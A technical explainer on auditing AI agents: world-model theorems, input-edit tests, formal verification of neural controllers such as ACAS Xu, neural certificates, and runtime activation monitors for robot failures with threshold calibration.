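There is no guarantee for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent must pick the action most likely to bring about the desired state, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. If every action had the same chance of success, any choice would be optimal, whether that chance was 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

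The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had explored for 500 steps and 0.034 for agents that had explored for 10,000. The algorithm worked even though these agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 only reduced the error from 0.034 to 0.031, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own errors about the environment. But the researchers had built an explicit world model into these agents. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find a model that is known to be there, but doesn't test the algorithm on a network trained without one.

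Richens and colleagues also object to interventions as evidence that an agent has a world model. Researchers who assume that the agent responds consistently when they alter its representations come close to assuming that it has one. The objection matters less in an audit, where the auditor measures how often the response is consistent, as Bush and colleagues did.

### Random choices and hidden states

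Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The auditor can have the agent choose between one slip and several lifts in a row without a slip. If a perfect agent chooses three lifts without a slip over one slip, then (1 − P)³ ≥ P, so P is at most 0.318. If it chooses one slip over four lifts without a slip, P is at least 0.276. These two choices confine P to a narrow range around the true value of 0.3. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

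The theorem also extends to environments that the agent can't fully observe, which include every real street. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof have no time limit. The agent can achieve them as well as anyone could by moving at random after its first action, so it only has to work out which option is more likely. Cifuentes notes that an agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result might therefore not hold for a car with 1.1 seconds to brake, since slow success is worthless there.

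The theorem concerns only the world model, so it doesn't show that an agent's estimate of the present state is right. The agent is given the present state in the original version and can't be wrong about it, but in the extended version it may not know the present state at all. A car could represent perfectly how braking affects the gap to a cyclist and still fail to register the cyclist ahead.

The algorithm also needs an agent that accepts goals like "at most five slips in 20 lifts", so it can't test a driving network that accepts only a route.

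### Changing one thing in the input

An auditor can test the present estimate without access to activations by changing one thing in the scene and keeping the rest the same. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials and makes tools to collect better materials, up to a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The player earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements.

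The researchers tested the agent's value function, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. They took states just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the value function reflects the rule, the version with both should have the highest value. It did in 95.6% of 3,483 states, compared with the 25% expected from ranking the versions at random. A network that merely associated diamonds with reward would also have assigned value to a diamond the agent couldn't collect.

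Other tests gave somewhat different success rates:

| Test | States | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Iron is worth most with a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water matters most when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Visible cows matter most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

The agent has no memory, so it can't recall which achievements it has already collected. Its value function apparently uses the inventory as a shortcut to judge how far the game has got. When the researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late state from the same episode, the late inventory lowered the estimated value of both states in 89.1% of 10,000 pairs. The shortcut usually works, but having a wooden pickaxe when near stone tends to lower the value, even though the player needs the pickaxe to collect the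 stone.

Naderi and colleagues replaced the diamond with stone, which the player can also collect, so the replacement wasn't neutral. All the diamond states came from successful episodes, so the tests don't explain what goes wrong in the 65% of episodes where the agent didn't collect a diamond.

The most important limit for an auditor is that the value function doesn't choose the actions. It helps train the policy, but the trained agent can act without it. An auditor should make the same changes but watch what the agent does. For a car, that means rendering a street with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, and with that vehicle's brake lights on and off. If the car brakes only when the lights are on, it is relying on the lights, not the distance.

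Crafter scenes are easy to edit because the world consists of separate symbols, and swapping one for another usually gives a normal-looking scene. Painting a vehicle out of a camera image can leave traces that never occur on a real road, so it is safer to change the simulator's scene and render it again. Even then, the test only shows that the car responds to the other vehicle. The auditor needs access to the activations to find out whether that response depends on the distance the probe decodes.

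### Why one step is not enough

A model can pass almost every test of its next step without a coherent picture of its situation. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that hold six discs each. A model that ignores the board and always treats all seven columns as open makes no mistake in the first six moves, because it takes at least six moves to fill a column.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) makes this problem precise for models that generate sequences one token at a time. It treats the world as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which moves are allowed in each and where they lead. A model recovers the automaton if, after any history, it allows exactly the sequences of further moves that the true state allows. The paper proves that a model does this if it perfectly predicts the allowed next moves after every history. But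 researchers usually measure the percentage of predictions that are valid, and the proof does not cover a model that scores 99%.

The paper gives an example of two states that allow exactly the same next moves. The shortest sequence that tells them apart is four moves long, and others are up to 30 moves long. A model that confuses the two states would pass any test of the next move but fail later.

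An auditor can run two checks. The first uses two different histories that lead to the same state, after which the model should allow the same continuations. The second uses histories that lead to different states, followed by a continuation that is valid from only one of those states. For an agent that plans routes, the first check might use two ways of reaching the same junction. If the agent allows different streets depending on how it got there, its picture of the city is inconsistent, even if every turn it suggested was legal.

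### Trials and time

The table shows how long the tests might take for a network that needs 50 milliseconds per evaluation, if the auditor runs them one after another. The sizes are examples.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Example | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing activations | Access to activations | 200 approaches of 30 decisions each, with one probe direction, 19 random ones and no push | 126,000 | 1 h 45 min |
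| Choosing between goals | An agent that accepts such goals | 2,000 transitions, 5 choices each | 10,000 | 8 min |
| Editing inputs | Control over the scene | 3,500 scenes in 4 versions | 14,000 | 12 min |
| Comparing continuations | Control over the history | 1,000 pairs of histories, each with a continuation of 30 moves | 60,000 | 50 min |

If the auditor halves the range of k each time, as Richens and colleagues suggest, five choices per transition are enough for 20 lifts. The 2,000 transitions are all the combinations of state, action and next state in their test environment. With 1,000 states instead of 20, it would have 5 million transitions, and the test would take about two weeks.

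Preparation can take much longer than the tests. Naderi and colleagues recorded 9.4 million steps to find their states, which would take more than five days at 50 milliseconds per step. Bush and colleagues had to design their levels by hand. In a moving car, there would be time for only one extra evaluation per 100-millisecond control cycle.

An auditor with one day should usually start by editing inputs, since this is quick and directly tests what the agent does. If the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle with its lights off, the developer already has something to fix. If the car does brake, the auditor can spend the rest of the day shifting the decoded distance in the same scenes.

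## Proving properties of the agent's decisions

A claim about every input in a range needs formal verification, because altering activations and editing scenes test only the situations the auditor tries. Formal verification works well for rules and small networks that take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, but much less well for networks that take camera images.

### Property, range and solver

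The auditor first states a property that relates the agent's inputs to its output. For the car at 15 m/s, the earlier braking rule becomes "if the obstacle is 24.75 metres away or less, brake at 6 m/s²". Every input needs a lower and an upper limit, here 0 and 24.75 metres. The auditor then runs a solver, a program that searches this range for an input that violates the property (a counterexample).

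If the solver finds a counterexample, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the agent on that input. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved. Solvers usually report a counterexample as "SAT" (satisfiable) and a proof as "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), which is easy to misread because "unsatisfiable" means the property holds.

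### Checking a tree path by path

For example, a decision tree might control a car's brakes with three tests. The first checks whether the speed is at most 12 m/s. If it is, the tree brakes when the obstacle is within 17 metres; otherwise, it brakes when the obstacle is within 25 metres. From a speed of v m/s, the car needs v²/12 + 0.4v metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the delay and one control cycle. The auditor wants to know whether the tree ever fails to brake when the obstacle is closer than that.

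Only two paths through the tree end in "carry on":

- The speed is at most 12 m/s and the distance is more than 17 metres. At these speeds the car needs at most 16.8 metres, so it always has enough room.
- The speed is above 12 m/s and the distance is more than 25 metres. At 15 m/s the car needs 24.75 metres, which is fine. At 16 m/s it needs 27.7, so carrying on at 26 metres is a mistake.

The property therefore holds for all speeds up to 15 m/s, but not for all speeds up to 16 m/s. When a developer reports that a property is "proved", the most important part of the report is the range over which it holds.

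A tree with 385 leaves needs at most 385 checks of this kind, so the work grows only as fast as the tree. But each check covers only one decision, so to prove that the car never hits anything during a whole approach, the auditor also needs equations for how the car and the obstacle move.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the ReLU is "active" and outputs the sum; otherwise it is "inactive" and outputs zero. Once the solver has determined which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and checking a property means solving a set of linear inequalities.

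Suppose a network for a car at 15 m/s takes the distance d and has two ReLUs:

n₁ = max(0, 30 − d)
n₂ = max(0, 24 − d)
braking = n₁ − n₂

The auditor wants to prove that it brakes at 6 m/s² or harder for every distance from 0 to 24.75 metres. Two ReLUs give four cases:

| n₁ | n₂ | Distances in the range | Braking (m/s²) | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 to 24 m | 6 | Holds |
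| Active | Inactive | 24 to 24.75 m | 30 − d | Fails |
| Inactive | Active | None | – | – |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | – | – |

At 24.75 metres the car brakes at only 5.25 m/s². Testing every whole metre from 0 to 24 would have missed this. If the developer changes 30 and 24 to 31 and 25, the first case covers the whole range and the property holds.

Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their proof turns any logic puzzle of a standard type into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. The exponential growth in verification time that Kohler and colleagues measured is consistent with this.

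Solvers can often rule out most cases without examining them. In the example, d is at most 24.75, so 30 − d is at least 5.25 and n₁ is always active, which rules out two of the four cases.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after five repairs to the same ReLU. Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the remaining ones often determined which were active.

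### Aircraft collision avoidance

The test case was ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to avoid another. It can advise "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities, and calculated the best advice for each state in advance. The resulting lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns because certified aircraft computers have limited memory.

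*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) replaced the table with neural networks that approximate it, cutting storage by a factor of 1,000. The version that Katz and colleagues tested has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

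Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also gives advice for all the states between those in the simulations, so Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties over continuous ranges. These are four of the results:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
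| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice for a distant, slow intruder, failed in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. They may well be right, but an auditor should be wary when people reinterpret a property after it has failed.

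An auditor should check the ranges a proof covers as carefully as its result. The proof for an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 960 feet per second for both aircraft. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft sideways only about 20 feet. The auditor should ask for a proof of the same property at distances where a turn could still help.

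Reluplex also calculates in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues added safeguards against rounding errors but acknowledge that these don't guarantee a correct answer.

### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their solvers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate limits on each layer's values and splits the problem where those limits are too loose.

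The 2026 competition still included the ACAS Xu networks, but it allowed an average of just under two minutes for each of 186 questions about them, whereas Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property in the table. The networks have also grown, from about 13,000 parameters in each ACAS Xu network to 138 million in the competition's largest image classifier. However, a question about an image classifier typically concerns small changes to one picture, a far narrower range than "every distance up to 24.75 metres".

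Solvers can be wrong too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds ("UNSAT") after only sampling inputs and searching near the most extreme outputs. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, so they aren't proofs. Vibecheck, which placed second, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. An auditor should check what an "UNSAT" result is based on and, for an important property, run a second solver that works differently.

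Rounding also remains a problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the limits. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. An auditor can avoid most of these disputes by asking for slightly more than the car needs, such as braking from 24.8 metres instead of 24.75.

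### A network with a table of its own mistakes

If an agent has a finite number of possible inputs, trying them all is a proof and needs no solver. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use this approach on two simplified, open-source versions of the aircraft system, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Their design, called a Safety Net, works as follows:

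1. Train a network on every entry in the lookup table. No entries are held back for testing, because the network is meant to memorise the table.
2. Run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong, with the correct advice, in a small table.
3. In flight, a check module looks in the small table first. If the current state is there, the system gives the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network.

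The horizontal system has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 states. On average they get 99.65% of the states right, which leaves about 190 per network for the small table. The vertical system has nine networks, each covering about 4 million states. They average 97.77%, which leaves about 90,000 per network. Even a poor network would give a correct system, but its small table would be larger. The two systems take up 4.8 and 223 megabytes, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for the full table.

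The horizontal system takes 20 microseconds on average to make a decision and the vertical one takes 46, while the aircraft system updates its advice about once a second. These averages come from a fast desktop processor, so they don't give the worst-case time on an aircraft computer, but they leave a very large margin. At these speeds, checking every state takes less than a minute for the horizontal system and about half an hour for the vertical one.

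This guarantees that the system gives the same advice as the lookup table at every point on a grid. Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each state to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has bearings 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which at 21,000 feet is about 1,650 feet to one side. The advice is certain to be right for the rounded position but may be wrong for the actual one. The original systems instead interpolate between the scores of neighbouring grid points, so a Safety Net can disagree with them between points.

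Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version by Damour and colleagues that did cover the space between grid points. It divided the states into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed went into the small table. But the check covered only one speed for each aircraft and one value of the time to loss of separation.

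Both versions assume that the lookup table is correct. The newer horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standards for the real system cover speeds up to about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues call their systems proofs of concept for this reason. The method also can't be extended to cameras, because even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible states.

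### Certificates checked during operation

A proof about single decisions doesn't rule out a series of reasonable decisions that ends in a collision. Engineers can rule this out with a certificate, a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is below zero in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or more, dB/dt ≥ −α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but it can't fall below zero.

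Together, these conditions guarantee that the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the car, B could be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

B = d − v²/12.

At 40 metres and 15 m/s, B is 21.25 metres. If the car keeps that speed, B falls by 15 metres every second. If it brakes at 6 m/s², B stays the same, because each metre it travels also shortens its braking distance by a metre. A car that brakes fully before B reaches zero therefore stops in time (ignoring the delay in the brakes).

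For more complicated systems, researchers train a network to represent B, often together with the controller. This network is called a neural certificate, and because it is learned, it may violate the conditions in some states. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested certificates for a satellite approaching another. The state has three numbers for position and three for velocity. A solver took 50 seconds to verify, over all states, a certificate with two layers of 8 ReLUs. It hadn't finished verifying a certificate with eight layers of 16 after two hours.

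Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, and only where the satellite could go next. At each step, their monitor uses the limits on thrust to calculate a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor looks for the boundary where B is zero and checks the certificate there. It does this separately for each pattern of active ReLUs, as in the two-neuron example, so each check involves only linear inequalities. If a check fails, the monitor raises a warning.

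This takes less computation because a system visits very few of its possible states. A grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has 10¹² points, while a single path through it needs only about 100. The reduction is smaller in practice because the exact path isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to check a region that grows the further ahead it checks.

The satellite's control cycle is 100 milliseconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. The solver had already shown that a certificate with 16 layers was faulty. For that certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 181 when it looked 200 steps ahead. Some of these may be false alarms, because a warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, even if the satellite would not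 have gone there.

The guarantee requires every check to finish within one control cycle, and an average check time can't establish that. Checks also take longer near the boundary, where the monitor has more patterns to examine and a late answer matters most. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running checks in parallel if they take too long.

The monitor must look far enough ahead for the system to react. The car takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 15 m/s, plus 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold. The method adds two control cycles, for a total of 3 seconds, or 30 steps.

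Even then, the warning can come too late. If an obstacle first appears 20 metres ahead, B is only 1.25 metres. The car travels 4.5 metres before its brakes take hold, so it will hit the obstacle even if the monitor raises the alarm and a fallback takes over instantly. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the safe region.

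### When the position comes from a camera

All these proofs start from numbers such as distance and speed, and none of them shows that the numbers are right. The aircraft systems get these numbers from sensor measurements or from position broadcasts by the other aircraft. A car may get them from a network that estimates them from camera images, and proving the braking rule doesn't correct that network's errors.

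One solution is to build the permitted errors into the property. With the tolerances set earlier (a distance up to 1 metre too long, a speed up to 0.5 m/s too low), an estimated speed of 15 m/s could mean a true speed of 15.5 m/s, at which the car needs 26.2 metres to stop. A true distance of 26.2 metres could be estimated as 27.2 metres, so the auditor has to prove that the car brakes fully at every estimated distance up to 27.2 metres. The repaired two-neuron network would fail because it brakes fully only up to 25 metres.

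The auditor has to show separately that the estimates stay within these limits, which usually means testing. If the errors stay within the limits in 3,000 independent approaches, the auditor can be 95% confident that errors exceed the limits in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 approaches. The final claim is that the car brakes in time whenever its estimates are within the limits, and that they nearly always are under the test conditions. This is weaker than a proof, but it makes clear which part depends on testing.

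A proof may also be able to cover the camera images themselves. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem in which one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The network has only five inputs, the distance and some numbers that vary the scene, so a solver can cover a whole range of them. In the competition, the generator feeds its images to a second network, and the solver checks the two together. An auditor could replace the second network with the car's distance estimator and try to prove that its error stays below 1 metre.

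Such a proof would cover every image the generator can produce within the range. But if the generator never produces a trailer lying on its side, the auditor still doesn't know whether the car would recognise one.

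## Monitoring the agent's activations while it acts

A proof that the car brakes in time holds only while the network's estimates stay within the limits the proof assumes, and tests before deployment cannot cover every street. While the car is driving, a runtime monitor can read the network's activations and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

Reading the agent's activations takes very little time, because the network has already computed them in order to act. A linear probe on 2,048 activations has about 2,048 weights, whereas a robot policy such as π0.5 has billions. Other kinds of monitor need more computation. Some make the policy produce several alternative actions and measure how much they differ. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFE* that two robot models took about 1.5 and 2.2 times as long to produce ten actions as to produce one. Other monitors pass the camera images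 to a second large model, such as Robometer, which has 4 billion parameters and needs about 550 milliseconds to judge a robot's progress from video. Robometer could give at most two answers in the 1.1 seconds that the car has to start braking.

### How far behind is the task?

The progress probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted to π0.5 becomes a monitor in four steps:

1. **Label the data.** Record successful runs only, here 50 for each of six simulated tasks. If a run lasts T steps, label step t with the share of the run that remains, 1 − t/T. In a run of 200 steps, step 50 gets the label 0.75. A program can do this without any human help.
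2. **Fit the probe.** Average one layer's activations over all tokens, and fit a linear probe that predicts the label.
3. **Calculate the lag.** While the robot works, take the probe's estimate and subtract the share that should remain by now, 1 − t/μ, where μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 200, the expected share at step 120 is 0.40. If the probe gives 0.65, the lag is 0.25.
4. **Compare the lag with a threshold.** Set the threshold on successful runs that the probe was not fitted to, and raise an alarm when the lag exceeds it. A robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers one.

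The researchers tested the monitor on 600 new runs, half of them failures, and marked by hand the moment at which each failure happened.

The monitor was scored by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. With 300 failed and 300 successful runs, there are 90,000 pairs of one failure and one success, and an AUROC of 0.909 means that the failed run scored higher in about 81,800 of them.

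The comparison included Robometer, FIPER and two versions of SAFE. SAFE, Gu and colleagues' monitor, learns a failure score from the activations of both successful and failed runs. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the results, while SAFE-LSTM has a memory. One part of FIPER flags unfamiliar images, and another flags uncertain actions.

| Monitor | Time per check | AUROC per run | AUROC per step | Failures caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Average point of detection |
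|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.026 ms | 0.909 | 0.788 | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.12 ms | 0.930 | 0.894 | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.18 ms | 0.923 | 0.851 | 72% | 53% |
| FIPER, images | 0.25 ms | 0.874 | 0.850 | – | – |
| FIPER, actions | 1.1 ms | 0.793 | 0.790 | – | – |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 550 ms | 0.922 | 0.830 | 72% | 56% |

In simulation, the progress probe did not beat SAFE on AUROC per step or per run, although Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their headline result of 0.788 as matching or exceeding SAFE and Robometer. That result is the AUROC per step, which measures how well a monitor separates the steps after a failure from all the others, and SAFE-MLP scores 0.894 on it. The AUROC per run, which uses the highest score in each run, is much closer, at 0.909 for the probe and 0.930 for SAFE-MLP. The probe is faster and needs no failed runs, while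 SAFE was trained on 300 of them. On tasks left out of the training data, the two were level per run (0.900 and 0.896), but SAFE-MLP was still ahead per step.

None of these monitors detects failures quickly. Halfway through a run, the progress probe had caught 19% of the failures and SAFE-LSTM had caught 37%. Even a check that takes 0.026 milliseconds doesn't help a car if the evidence takes several seconds to build up.

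The progress probe also works partly as a timer. The share of the task that should remain keeps falling after the average run length, μ, has passed. If μ is 200 steps, that share is −0.30 at step 260, so the lag is 0.30 even if the probe outputs 0, meaning that the task is nearly done. Because a failed run is one that hasn't succeeded by the time limit, elapsed time alone might separate many failures from successes, without any access to activations. The comparison doesn't include elapsed time as a baseline, and an auditor should add it. Elapsed time is unlikely to explain everything, though. Probes fitted in the same way to Robometer's activations, before any fine-tuning, had an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.93 for π0.5. The general vision-language model that π0.5 builds on reached 0.88, so here too most of the signal did not come from robot training.

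The researchers tested the probe on 120 runs of six tasks with a real robot arm and report an average per-step AUROC of 0.78, the highest of all the monitors. The plain mean of the six scores they list is 0.72, lower than the 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, which flags activations unlike those in successful runs. Their average may weight the tasks differently. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans, where it scored 0.26, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Spilled beans fill only a small part of the image, and the researchers suspect that they barely change the activations. But the probe scored 0.84 on the same task after training on other tasks. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only 20 runs per task.

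### Learning from the steps before a failure

SAFE's training labels mark every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps after the failure itself, such as dropping a cup. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches a monitor to recognize runs that have failed, when it should learn to recognize runs that are about to fail. They leave the steps after the failure out of the training data for their monitor, VLA-TuG.

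Each time the policy plans its next movements, VLA-TuG takes one layer's activations and averages them separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. A recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters turns the resulting 6,144 numbers into a failure score, using memory carried over from earlier steps. For training labels, the researchers had the AI model Gemini mark the moment in each video when the mistake became apparent.

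They count a detection only if the alarm comes at or before that moment. Their main measure is again an area under a curve, but it covers only false-positive rates up to 40%, and they express it as a percentage. A monitor whose alarms were unrelated to the outcome would score about 20, not 50. The table gives the results on tasks the monitors had not seen. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten long simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-X is a larger benchmark from which the researchers took 218 tasks.

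| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T N1.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar parts | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG led clearly on new skills, scoring 30% higher than SAFE-LSTM. It also led on LIBERO-10 with π0.5, but its results there varied by about 21 points between data splits. On the real robot, all three monitors were close to chance, and SAFE-LSTM overtook VLA-TuG when the marked failure times were moved one second later. The same change did not affect the ranking on LIBERO-X.

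On LIBERO-X, the other labelling schemes tested scored 24% to 50% lower on average than VLA-TuG's. However, VLA-TuG's labels mark every step before the mistake as a failure, back to the start of the run. A monitor can therefore score well by recognising scenes in which the robot usually fails, and an alarm at the first step counts as early. An auditor should check when the alarms come. If most come before the robot has moved, the monitor is responding to the task's difficulty rather than to what happens during the run.

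VLA-TuG takes a median of 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics card and 0.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but the slowest check could take much longer. In LIBERO-X, the policy plans eight movements at a time and runs once every 400 milliseconds, so the monitor gets new activations only that often. A car at 15 m/s would travel 6 metres between readings.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold from successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. The simplest version works like this:

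1. Note the highest score in each of n successful runs.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm limit α, calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the k-th score as the threshold.

With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 95. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only five of those lie above the threshold. The limit applies to the whole run, which is what an operator cares about, and not to each step. Gu and colleagues use a threshold that changes during a run, which suits a score that accumulates.

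A strict limit requires a lot of data. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs per split on their real robot, so they could not set a limit below about 7%.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the auditor might have collected. The threshold from one particular set can easily have a true rate of 3% or 7%. Since the method uses only successful runs, it sets no limit on how many failures the monitor misses.

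Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues that can limit false alarms and late detections together. It needs both failed and successful runs. The auditor assumes that each candidate threshold breaks one of the limits, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

Suppose the false-alarm limit is 20%, and a threshold raises 8 false alarms in 80 successful runs. If its true false-alarm rate were 20%, it would raise 8 or fewer about 1.3% of the time. The threshold fails the test, because the researchers start their search from 40 thresholds and want at most a 10% chance of accepting any bad one, so this probability can be at most 0.25% (10% divided by 40). A threshold with 6 false alarms would pass, but would then have to pass the same kind of test on the failed runs, for the share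 of failures it catches in time. If no threshold passes both tests, the method doesn't return one, and the developer learns before deployment that the monitor and the data can't support those limits.

The researchers tried the method on 14 splits of LIBERO-X and often could not certify a threshold. They report no certified threshold with a false-alarm limit of 10%. With limits from 15% to 50%, 7 to 10 of the splits had one. The guarantees were also modest. With false alarms limited to 20%, the method was guaranteed to catch only 35% of failures in time.

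The paper's summary states that the bounds on missed detections and false alarms held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, where a run is one of 14 splits. That figure refers only to the false-alarm limit, which held in 40% to 86% of the splits that received a threshold. The 86% is six splits out of seven, and the other seven had no threshold. The limit on late detections held in 57% to 90% of certified splits. The paper reports the two limits separately, so it isn't clear how often both held at once.

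Conformal calibration, by comparison, kept to its false-alarm limit on unseen tasks in at most 21% of splits over the same range of limits. This comparison overstates the advantage of Learn-then-Test, which keeps to its limit partly by staying well below it. With a limit of 20%, Learn-then-Test gave 15.5% false alarms on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. Conformal calibration with a limit of 10% did almost the same, with 15.6% false alarms and 35.3% of failures caught in time. The benefits of Learn-then-Test for an auditor are that it sets a limit on missed failures and returns no threshold without enough evidence.

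Neither guarantee covers unseen tasks, because both methods assume that the calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. Conformal calibration with a 20% limit gave 19.2% false alarms on familiar tasks and 37.2% on unseen ones. Rain would also break the assumption for a car calibrated on dry roads, as would retraining the network, which changes the activations themselves. After any such change, the auditor should not rely on the old limits until someone recalibrates the monitor.

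### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a car's monitor raises a false alarm in one control cycle out of 1,000. At ten cycles a second there are 600 in a minute, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ = 45%.

If the false alarms come in bursts of ten, their average number stays the same, but the chance that a given minute contains any drops to about 6%. To average no more than one false alarm in eight hours of driving, the monitor could raise a false alarm in at most one of every 288,000 cycles.

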